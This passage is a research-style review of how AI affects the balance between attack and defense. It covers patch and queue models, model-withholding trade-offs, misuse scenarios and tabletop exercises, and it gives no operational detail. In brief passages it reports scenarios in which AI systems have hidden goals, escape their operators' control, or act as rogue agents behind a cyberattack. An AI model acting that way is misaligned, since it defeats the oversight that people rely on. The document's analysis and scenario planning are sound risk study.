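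If each measure reaches only half the population, fourfold cleaner air cuts half of transmission to a quarter and leaves the other half unchanged. Transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × ¼, or 62.5 percent of its original level, which is only a 1.6-fold reduction. The same calculation gives 1.5 for testing and 1.2 for the immune boost. If each measure reaches people at random, the three reductions multiply to about 2.9.

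| Share covered by each measure | Cleaner air | Testing and quarantine | Immune boost | All three together | Measles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Nine in ten | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Half | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

Better technology would not make up for the missing coverage. Even if all three measures blocked transmission completely wherever they were in place, half coverage would cut the spread only eightfold. Buterin's imperfect versions would cut it further at nine-tenths coverage.

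The calculation treats the population as evenly mixed, but people who lack one measure will often lack the others. If the same half of the population had all three, the average reduction would be only about 1.9-fold, and if the unprotected people mostly met one another, the disease would spread among them almost as if the measures did not exist. The measures also overlap, because a person quarantined at home gets no benefit from the filter at the office. An attacker could also choose a disease that spreads long before a test can detect it, which would make the threefold figure too high. However, the calculation is too pessimistic about filters, because they protect whole rooms. An official who equipped half of all rooms, starting with crowded schools and trains, could prevent much more than half of infections.

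Buterin's picture of success also depends on coverage. In *d/acc* he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, although only about 60 percent of people wear masks when an air tester warns them and stay home when they test positive. That is enough in his story because heavy air filtering is already widespread. If filters cut transmission fourfold everywhere and 60 percent of people follow a measure that cuts it threefold, transmission falls by a factor of about 6.7. If the filters cover only half of transmission, it falls by a factor of about 2.7.

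None of the air-cleaning technology in that story needs a more capable AI model. Buterin complained to 80,000 Hours that protections such as air filtering were not happening, though they would take no coercion and at most about $5 billion of government money. A model can help design a cheaper filter, but somebody still has to buy it and install it in each building, and whoever pays gets only part of the benefit. Software is easier to distribute, since a phone maker can send a fix to millions of phones overnight. But extortionists can skip patched hospitals and look for an unpatched one, so patching lacks the benefit of herd immunity, in which enough immune people also protect the rest by leaving a disease too few ways to spread.

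## Models of offense and defense and the assumptions that decide the story

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens when AI makes both attackers and defenders twice as good at finding software flaws. In this model, the two gains don't necessarily cancel out, because the result depends on how hard both sides were already looking.

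In the model, a program contains N flaws that nobody knows about. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender removes everything it finds. The attacker can use only what the defender missed, which on average is

A × (N − D) / N.

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. When both search a little, they mostly find different flaws, but once the defender has found nearly all of them, almost any flaw the attacker finds is one the defender has found too. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions, where a thin line of troops has gaps and a dense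 one doesn't. So a modest improvement in AI could make software less safe even if a much larger one would make it safer.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker and defender search for software flaws independently, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. Dropping the first assumption helps the defender. If both sides run the same open-weight model and it tends to find the same flaws, the attacker will find little that the defender hasn't already fixed. New flaws help the attacker, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win clearly only if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers add them.

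The comparison also assumes that both sides make equal efforts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that the comparison matters only if companies actually invest in defense. If the attacker finds 50 of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 10, the attacker is left with 45 that the defender missed.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives the opposite curve. In its model, the defender may start with the advantage and lose some of it as it invests more, because the added defensive AI gives the attacker's AI more to undermine. This seems to describe AI systems that watch a network for intruders better than it describes repairs, since a flaw does not return once someone has removed it.

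### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's equation, a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write and test a fix, and release it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has made suspected flaws easy to produce and that this later work is now the bottleneck.

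Pesoli and colleagues' best example is the Firefox browser. Over two weeks, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to send 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. About one in five (22) were real vulnerabilities. Nobody published the cost of checking the reports, but if an expert charges $100 to $250 an hour and spends half an hour to two hours on each, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000. Pesoli and colleagues guess that running the model for such a campaign might cost $5,000 to $20,000, so the checking could easily cost more than the search.

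Mozilla coped, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, but it has paid staff and automated testing. The compression library's two volunteers have neither, and one plausible but mistaken report can use up an evening.

After finding a flaw, attackers must also turn it into a working attack. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to do this with Firefox flaws and got two crude attacks, which worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections switched off. Pesoli and colleagues add that criminals take the cheapest reliable route, which is often a stolen password. Therefore, if criminals find more flaws that defenders don't know about, break-ins won't necessarily rise in proportion.

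Whether offense or defense comes out ahead also depends on what counts as a successful defense. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend identical computers in 23 matches of 15 minutes, with two teams in each. Defending agents fixed at least one flaw 54.3 percent of the time, while attacking agents got into the opponent's machine 28.3 percent of the time. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent if they also had to keep the machine's services running, and to 15.2 percent if they had to keep out every intruder as well. Neither stricter figure differs significantly from the attackers' rate, though 46 attempts on each side are too few to rule out a real difference. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the agents' software. A hospital needs the strictest kind of success, because a patch that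 takes its records offline does some of the same harm as an extortion attack.

### When both sides speed up

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models an organisation's unrepaired flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue and leave when somebody patches or exploits them. The paper then assumes that AI makes these processes four times as fast.

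| Case | Average backlog | Exploits per unit of time | Share of new flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.48% | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI speeds up attack and defense fourfold | 42.48% | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI speeds up attack only | 80.54% | 13.23 | 66% |

The backlog percentages give the average number of open flaws as a percentage of a reference level that Yun and colleagues chose for drawing the graph, so 42 percent does not mean that 42 percent of systems are vulnerable. The last column, which divides exploits by new flaws, is easier to interpret. With equal acceleration, each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before, but exploits come four times as often because new flaws do.

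That last part is an assumption. In both AI cases, Yun and colleagues also make new flaws appear four times as fast, so the bottom row combines faster attackers with sloppier or more abundant code. The figures also don't quite add up. A steady queue must lose flaws as fast as it gains them, but in the first case 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, while patches and exploits account for at most 4.56. The model is best read as an illustration of what happens when defenders fall behind.

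*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gets a much worse result from equal acceleration. In its model, each attacker working on a flaw draws in more attackers, and one flaw can suffer many exploits before defenders repair it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than defenders both find flaws and clear the repair queue. In the starting case, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25 and clear them at 0.20, and the average flaw suffers 34 exploits. Doubling the speed of both sides raises these rates to 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. Although repair is now very fast, attackers multiply faster than defenders find flaws, so the average becomes infinite. Most flaws still suffer few exploits, but the rare flaws that go unnoticed for a long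 time suffer enough to make the average infinite.

The two papers disagree because they hold different things fixed. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive, from 0.40 to 0.80, but leave the rate at which attackers finish and move on at 0.25, so the growth rate more than triples. They also keep the supply of new flaws constant, which is why repair improves sixfold. If AI doubled every rate in their model, the same events would happen twice as fast but the average would stay at 34. In their alternative version, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average stays finite whatever the defenders do. Whether "equal" AI progress favours attackers therefore depends on what AI speeds up, including whether it writes more flawed code.

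In both queueing models, attackers do not respond to changes in the defense. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker chooses its effort after seeing the defender's, so faster repair makes attacking less worthwhile and reduces the number of break-ins as well as their length. This should hold for extortionists, who want money, but is much less likely to hold for the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

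### How long a head start has to be

Suppose defenders get a capable model before attackers do. They need 30 days to find a flaw with it, 20 to write and test a fix, and 60 to get the fix installed everywhere, or 110 days in all. The exposure window is the time during which attackers have the model and some machines are still unprotected:

exposure = 110 days − head start, or zero if the head start is longer.

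A head start of 120 days leaves no exposure. A head start of 60 days leaves 50 days of exposure, even though the fix comes out on day 50, before the attackers have the model. Halving the search time would cut that exposure by only 15 days, while halving the installation time would cut it by 30, as much as 30 more days of head start.

These are round numbers, and measured lags and patch gaps vary widely. The arithmetic also covers only attackers who need the model to find the flaw. Once the fix is public, others can look for the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so even with a 120-day head start, unpatched machines are at some risk from day 50 to day 110.

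The example also treats 110 days as the same for everybody. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lets the times vary at random. If defenders finish at an average rate d, attackers find a substitute for the model at an average rate s, and the developer releases the model publicly after a time t, then the chance that a defender finishes before both is

d / (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)t)).

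Suppose defenders take 110 days on average and attackers take 1.05 years, Commey's illustrative figure, to find a substitute. A 120-day head start then gives a defender only a 59 percent chance of being protected, mainly because about a third of defenders take longer than 120 days. With a 60-day head start, the chance is 39 percent. Real delays may be even more uneven. In records of 4,410 flaws in open-source projects, Yun and colleagues found many more very long repair times than this kind of formula predicts. In another of Commey's examples, defenders average two years and attackers three months. A one-year head start then works 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited one would hardly do better.

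Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency can steal weights or use a foreign model, but a small charity that runs a server often can't. In Commey's starting case, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need 1.43. After a year, 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still be without one, so an immediate release would have given something new to a larger share of defenders. But it would also have given the model to opportunists, who would otherwise have found no substitute and who are the people vulnerable-world scenarios are mostly about.

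Commey compares keeping the model closed, giving defenders a head start before release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with hardly any. Each policy comes out best under some assumptions. In the starting case, the head start narrowly beats releasing the weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards wins 43.6 percent of the time. That figure depends on which combinations Commey chose to include, and none of the values comes from data, so it is not the probability that release with safeguards is the right policy. Widening the ranges of assumed values raised the share of cases won by keeping the model closed from 7.7 to 32.3 percent.

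### The historical objection

Some people doubt that technology shifts the balance between offense and defense much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed defenses. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a surge in biological attacks. The share of the population killed in war shows no clear trend since 1400, although armies went from swords to aircraft. One explanation is that most attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold the land they take, and a criminal gang must protect its own servers, so a technology that helps with only attack or only defense changes the balance less than it seems to.

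This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, especially for software, where the record is long. But war deaths and hacking losses depend on how many people want to attack and how much everyone spends on protection, as well as on the offense-defense balance. Yun and colleagues' model predicts steady losses, as a share of flaws, when both sides speed up together, so the historical record doesn't refute it. The record is weaker evidence about a period of months when only one side has a much better tool. The balance has also clearly shifted in some periods, as when cannons made castle walls obsolete. And the explanation fails for the attackers who matter most in vulnerable-world scenarios, because someone who doesn't expect to survive an attack has nothing to defend. Rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, regardless of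 the trend in war deaths.

### Six assumptions, for software and for biology

These models and the arguments of Bostrom and Buterin depend on six quantities. Commey gives a similar list and notes that nobody has measured the quantities on it.

*How much skill AI replaces.* In software, a model can be useful to attackers even if it often fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that when an attempt costs little, attackers can fail repeatedly and still profit from a few successes. In biology, a failed attempt can waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and it may injure the attacker, so a model has to be more reliable to replace the same amount of skill.

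The number of people who want to attack depends on the kind of attack. Many want to break into computers because it pays. Very few want to start an epidemic, but one success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

*The diffusion lag.* In software, an eight-month lag could be enough if defenders have the model and use it, since it is more than twice the 110 days in the example. Eight months is too short to put air filters in every school, but a would-be poisoner who downloads a model still has to find a laboratory, which gives biological defenders extra time that doesn't depend on AI.

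The outcome in these models depends partly on how fast defenders find and install fixes. Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but in biology there may be no fix to copy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, a better model helps defenders little, however long their head start.

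The outcome depends partly on how completely defenses cover the weakest targets. Protecting some people from a disease can also help those who are unprotected, but patching has no equivalent of this herd immunity, so an unpatched clinic stays exposed however well other hospitals protect themselves.

The outcome depends partly on whether defenders can contain an attack that succeeds. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* describes how network operators can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how fast data leaves, and lock accounts. In its model, the relative speed of attackers and defenders matters most when there are few layers of defense. A hospital with good backups can recover from a break-in. But locking accounts cannot stop a contagious disease, which copies itself without further help from the attacker. The closest equivalent in software is a program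 that spreads from server to server.

Containment probably matters most for whether a catastrophe happens. If defenders can contain each attack, a large number of attackers means steady losses, as with fraud today. If they can't, a handful of attackers with poor odds may be enough. Each family of scenarios fills in the six values differently:

| Assumption | Vulnerable-world scenarios | Defensive-diffusion scenarios | Tiered-access scenarios |
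|---|---|---|---|
| Skill that AI replaces | Enough for beginners to cause a disaster | Little for attackers; a great deal for short-staffed defenders | Enough to justify holding back the strongest capabilities |
| People who want to attack | Few, but enough that one succeeds | Few who are capable, and good defenses discourage them | Many opportunists whom checks stop, and a few experts whom they don't |
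| Diffusion lag | Too short to prepare | Matters little, because defenders use the same models | Long enough to use, if defenders get the model first |
| Finding and installing fixes | Slower than attacks | Faster than attacks | Fast enough to finish within the head start |
| Coverage of the weakest | Patchy, and attackers look for the gaps | Wide, through automatic updates and shared protections | Wide, if the chosen defenders protect products that everyone uses |
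| Containing one success | Impossible or too late | Usually possible | Possible for most attacks; access to the rest stays closed |

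## Written scenarios and the problem of vivid plots

Anyone who writes a scenario about AI misuse has to settle the same six assumptions, usually without listing them. The writer also decides what the defenders are allowed to do, and that decision can determine the ending in advance.

### A Wild West without new laws

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for 2030 to help officials test their policies. They date from January 2024 and appear in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). In the AI "Wild West" scenario, big companies, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states all offer moderately capable models, and almost anyone can use them. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud, foreign states steal trade secrets, and the police can't keep up. Fraud slows the economy, but new industries appear, people who use AI well become more productive,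 and nobody causes a catastrophe.

The story depends on three developments, all set in 2025. Sellers on the dark web begin offering add-ons that adapt open models for identity theft and phishing. Companies launch new social and shopping platforms before they have worked out how to moderate them. Authoritarian states start selling cheap, capable AI around the world. The third development has more or less happened. According to GO-Science's 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it had trained for a fraction of what its Western rivals spent, and China has since become the leader in open-weight models.

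GO-Science deliberately left new UK policies out of these scenarios so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also left out any largely favourable future, and it acknowledges that a government that does nothing new until 2030 is implausible. So the Wild West scenario shows only how bad mass access might be if the authorities made no effort to adapt.

Both editions score each scenario from 1 to 5 on several scales. One covers access, including how many companies compete to build the best models. Another covers safety, which the update calls security.

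| Scenario | Edition | Access | Safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2024 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2024 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 2024 | 1 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| Slow Burn | 2026 | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 5 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 2026 | 1 | 4 |
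| Take-Off | 2026 | Low | 1 |

All three scenarios with the widest access score 1 or 2 for safety, and neither edition contains a defensive-diffusion scenario in which everyone has the best models and security is good. This pattern reflects how the scenarios were chosen and is not a finding about the world. For the first edition, GO-Science combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those it judged implausible or incoherent, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the most diverse and informative set of five. It is reasonable to link wide access with poor security, since open models are hard to monitor and their safeguards are easy to remove. But GO-Science also notes that openness helps outsiders test models for faults. An official who read only these scenarios would not encounter Buterin's argument for strengthening defenses.

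Narrow access doesn't guarantee safety either. In Take-Off, the United States controls the leading systems, but security still scores 1 because those systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical infrastructure.

The update's two slow-progress scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, come closest to a controlled comparison. In both, AI outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030, and open models have closed much of the gap with closed ones. In Slow Burn, AI makes it easier to find and fix flaws, and new software has far fewer of them, so defense generally keeps pace. In Open Frontier, AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and offense generally outpaces defense. The narrative explains why better open models help attackers, but not why defenders with the same cheap models do worse than in Slow Burn. This may be partly because organisations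 in Open Frontier give AI more access and autonomy, which probably gives attackers more to hijack. The low score also covers AI systems that escape their operators' control, which is not misuse. The comparison shows that outcomes depend heavily on what is assumed about defenders, but it gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

### Defense that pays for itself

The d/acc Pathway, a scenario from the Foresight Institute, comes closer to filling the gap. It imagines how Buterin's programme might look by 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it for the institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, after interviewing Buterin and a dozen others. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it as a starting point for criticism and stress-testing, not as a prediction or endorsement. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions on the scenario's milestones.

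In this future, control is spread widely by design. Communities own solar panels, batteries and small farms, and AI software shifts electricity between the national grid, local batteries and electric cars. Defenders can build whatever they can pay for. The turning point comes when equipment gets cheaper and owners find new income, for example by selling stored power to the grid, so protection against blackouts pays for itself. This partly answers the critics who asked Buterin who would pay, but it works best for electricity. It is harder to see how an air filter in a school would earn money. In the scenario, richer communities would also have several days of backup power while poorer regions stayed vulnerable.

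A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post objected that batteries are still far too expensive for days of storage, and that growing food in containers under artificial light is inefficient. Nobody could have made those objections to a general call for resilience, because it would not name specific technologies whose cost and efficiency could be checked.

### A disaster taken as given

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that something has already gone wrong and then work out why. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Stephen Casper and his co-authors study how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Distributors matter because sites like Hugging Face decide which models to host. The turning points are avoidable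 mistakes, so the pre-mortem is about what governments and companies should do differently, whereas GO-Science holds government action constant to see what happens.

The pre-mortem ends with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions, meaning ones that events could prove wrong, about how the first such attack may occur. To take an invented example, a prediction that the attackers will have downloaded their model would be wrong if they turned out to have used a closed one. Making the predictions in advance is a strength, because almost any cause can look obvious after an attack. But they concern how an attack would happen, not whether one will, so they can't be tested until the first attack, which will test them only once. And since a pre-mortem assumes the disaster happens, it can't be evidence that the disaster is likely.

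### Movie-plot threats

In 2005 the American security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about "movie-plot threats", dangers so specific and dramatic that they could come from a film, such as crop dusters spreading anthrax or terrorists in scuba gear. He argued that defending against a particular plot works only if the defenders guess right. If a city spends heavily on guarding its trains and the bomber goes to a shopping centre, the money is wasted. He preferred spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers choose.

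Some terrorism researchers are similarly doubtful about AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the threats people expect are hypothetical and shaped by speculative worst cases. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, which is a good reason to doubt a plot in which a small group picks the most sophisticated weapon it can imagine. But an open-weight model is also cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and it may become reliable. The Combating Terrorism Center article itself traces modern terrorism partly to a technology that was new at the time, dynamite, invented in 1867.

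Vivid plots may also distract the companies that build AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. Broekaret and Clarke, who study jihadist groups, think technology that makes attacks easier to plan and prepare is especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both are so decentralized. They expect both stories of pandemonium and naive optimism about AI to age badly.

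### Five steps at 50 percent

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed why detail can persuade people when it shouldn't. They described a woman named Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. About 85 percent of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect.

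Experts make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent, although a suspension accompanied by an invasion is just one way a suspension could happen.

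Suppose a misuse scenario has five steps. A group gets a capable model to help it, the model's advice is correct, the group gathers what it needs without being noticed, it makes no serious mistake, and nobody contains the damage in time. If each step has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole plot is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3 percent.

This plot can't be more likely than "an attack of some kind", because it is one such attack. A reader may still find it more believable, since no single step sounds far-fetched and a good writer can make each one seem to follow naturally from the last.

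It would also be a mistake to conclude that the chance of any attack is 3 percent. Suppose there are 20 different plots, all of which depend on the same first step (either such groups can get a capable model to help them or they can't) and are otherwise independent. Once the first step has happened, each plot has a chance of 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, so it fails 93.75 percent of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

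0.5 × (1 − 0.9375²⁰) ≈ 36 percent.

If defenders block one of the 20 plots completely, the total falls from 36 percent to 35. If they instead cut the chance of the shared first step from 50 percent to 10, the total falls to 7 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why Schneier preferred general measures. A detailed plot draws attention to details that are usually unique to it, and away from the steps that many plots share.

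Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic as well. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, since even ten steps at 80 percent each give a combined probability of only 11 percent. The probability of each step has to be conditional on the success of the earlier ones. A group that has completed three difficult steps has shown that it is competent and determined, so its chance at the fourth is much better than an average group's.

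### What a specific plot is good for

Plots are most useful where there are no past events to count. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use "Lucretius problem" to mean the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They think the main weakness of frontier AI risk analysis is that nobody can fill in the list of possible catastrophes, so there is nothing to assign probabilities to. They therefore propose systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining them with quantitative work.

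This could help because someone who could think of only two of the 20 plots would put the total risk at 6 percent instead of 36. Reading about Poland may likewise have reminded one group of forecasters of a cause that the other group overlooked. If so, they were right to raise their estimate, but they should have raised it for any break in relations, not just one that came with an invasion.

A specific plot can also expose a missing safeguard. The 9/11 Commission listed imagination first among the American government's failures, yet one of the most useful remedies was a stronger cockpit door, which stops hijackers whatever they plan to do with the aircraft. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly traces six AI risks from the initial hazard to the harm to find places to intervene. In the story of the compression library, one way to intervene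 is to give the volunteers computing time, because they have no machine that could run the model. A fund that did this for maintainers would protect many other libraries too.

Detailed scenarios sometimes get things right. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues point out in *AI 2027* that a scenario one of them wrote in August 2021 correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though it got many other things wrong. That is a reason to judge a scenario's claims one at a time instead of accepting or rejecting the whole story.

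### Success stories are plots too

The story in which the maintainers win also depends on five steps: a timely scan, discovery of the flaw, a fix that works, quick publication and automatic updates. If each step has a 50 percent chance, that ending has about a 3 percent chance. Buterin's story of a pandemic in 2042 also needs several things to go right.

The two kinds of story differ somewhat as evidence, however. An attacker needs one complete chain of steps to work, while defenders have to break every chain, though each in only one place. A story in which one attack fails is therefore weak evidence about the next attack. A story about a safeguard that would stop many attacks is better evidence, even if its plot is unlikely. For example, the filters in Buterin's story would slow any airborne disease, including ones nobody released on purpose.

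When a research company showed the first edition's five scenarios to 32 members of the British public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. GO-Science thinks this was partly because it wrote the scenarios to highlight problems, but participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them. The group was small, and people may worry about AI for good reasons, but how easily someone can picture a disaster is poor evidence of how likely it is.

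### Checks for any misuse scenario

1. Find out what the scenario is for. GO-Science gives no likelihoods because it wrote its scenarios to test policies, and a pre-mortem assumes the disaster. Neither is a reason by itself to think a catastrophe more likely.

2. Check who has the model and from what date. If attackers get it on Monday and no defender seems to have it on Tuesday, the writer should explain why.

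3. List what the defenders aren't allowed to do. If the writer has ruled out new laws, or has made every official honest and quick, change that and see whether the ending survives.

4. Ask what AI contributes. If the group could have done the same thing with a search engine, or would have chosen a cheaper weapon, the story says little about mass access to AI.

5. Estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Then ask how many other routes lead to the same harm and which steps they share.

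6. Change the city, the target and the weapon. A recommendation that still makes sense is worth more than one that stops only this plot.

7. Write the opposite ending while changing as few facts as possible. The facts that have to change are the ones worth arguing about. The two endings for the compression library are an example.

8. Ask what would count against the scenario, and by when. The Wild West has dated turning points that anyone can now check. If a scenario has no dates and no observable milestones, even ten quiet years won't show that it was wrong.

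## Tabletop exercises and expert forecasts

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of tabletop exercises about AI crises. Ten to sixteen people play the president's senior security advisers for two hours. They represent the interests of their office but needn't imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the facilitator gives them a second batch of scripted events, called injects, set about a week later, which may undermine what they have just decided. Note-takers record the discussion, and the researchers compare the notes from several groups in an after-action report.

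In an exercise that Smith and colleagues ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the players learn only in the second round that rogue AI agents are behind it. The scenario doesn't involve human misuse, but the players' reactions would matter in a misuse case too. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI, so they badly wanted a quick way to identify the attacker. If human attackers used an open-weight model, identifying them would be even harder, because no developer would have a record of their requests.

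Two older exercises were models for later ones. In Dark Winter, in June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack. Within two simulated weeks, the disease had reached 25 American states and the vaccine was running out. The designers assumed that each early case would infect ten other people, whereas studies of historical outbreaks suggest about 3.5 to 6. In the third round of infection, one initial case leads to 1,000 new cases at the designers' rate, but 125 if each person infects five. In Clade X, which Johns Hopkins University ran in 2018, a fictional group that wanted to shrink the world's population released an engineered virus that killed about 150 million people.

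### Exercises in which AI helps the attackers

*Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) describes an exercise that FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Twenty-four senior people from governments, companies and charities worked in pairs to represent countries and organisations, including India, the World Health Organization and an invented coalition for responsible AI. In the scenario, a new respiratory virus kills a fifth of the people it infects, and AI helps scientists produce a vaccine within about seven months. An anarchist group then claims responsibility, having recruited disgruntled scientists, stolen equipment and materials from a high-security laboratory, and used AI tools to design the virus. Because the group also had scientists and stolen materials, it is hard to say how much the AI added.

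The organisers' main lesson about prevention was that AI can't produce a virus without somebody making its DNA. Laboratories can order DNA, and many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but in 2024 the checks were voluntary and buyers could use a less careful supplier. The players also discussed a 100-day timeline for producing vaccines. CEPI, the vaccine funder that supported the exercise, had already been promoting that target, so the exercise is not independent evidence for it.

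A year later in Munich, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, ran a more detailed scenario with 14 players, described in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025). The players included public health and security experts, the head of the German army's microbiology institute, and two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order. In the scenario, a virus that paralyses one patient in ten appears in several cities at once in July 2026. Investigators trace it to KILL-9, an extremist group that includes trained virologists and posed as a start-up to buy equipment and DNA. The group used biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict, for instance, the shape of a protein. AI also speeds up work on a vaccine, but distribution begins only in August 2027, by which time 60 million people have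 died.

Most players thought that only skilled people could use such design tools to make a virus like this one, but they expected that to change once a chatbot could turn a plain request into instructions for the design tools and robotic laboratories. Some replied that attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. One player thought AI would help small groups more with attack and states more with defense, because states that want such weapons already have the expertise. There would then be more potential attackers, but governments would also be better able to stop them.

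The players preferred managed access, a form of tiered access, to the other remedies they considered. Anyone could register for a low-risk tool, while a riskier one would require proof of scientific credentials and a documented project. The players rated managed access moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back research if done well. They were less confident about building checks into the tools, and one player said existing checks "aren't very good".

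RAND has run its own biological scenario ten times, with 119 participants in all. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top request was better monitoring for new diseases. Their other recommendations depended on questions the exercise could not answer, such as whether AI only helps people who could already make a weapon or also enables others to make one. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular groups.

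The exercise closest to the question of mass access is about hacking. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the first round, criminals use FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers can pressure the developer, but only by admitting that they backed a dangerous product. In the second round, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lose that leverage.

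Hospitals and power companies could download the open-weight model too, but none of the priorities that Shamir and colleagues draw from the sessions is to put it in defenders' hands. Most are about government, such as agreeing in advance when an incident becomes a national crisis, checking how exposed critical systems are, and being able to test models without relying on their developers. One proposal, to simulate attacks on critical systems, comes close. The phone maker in the compression library story did much the same when it scanned its own products.

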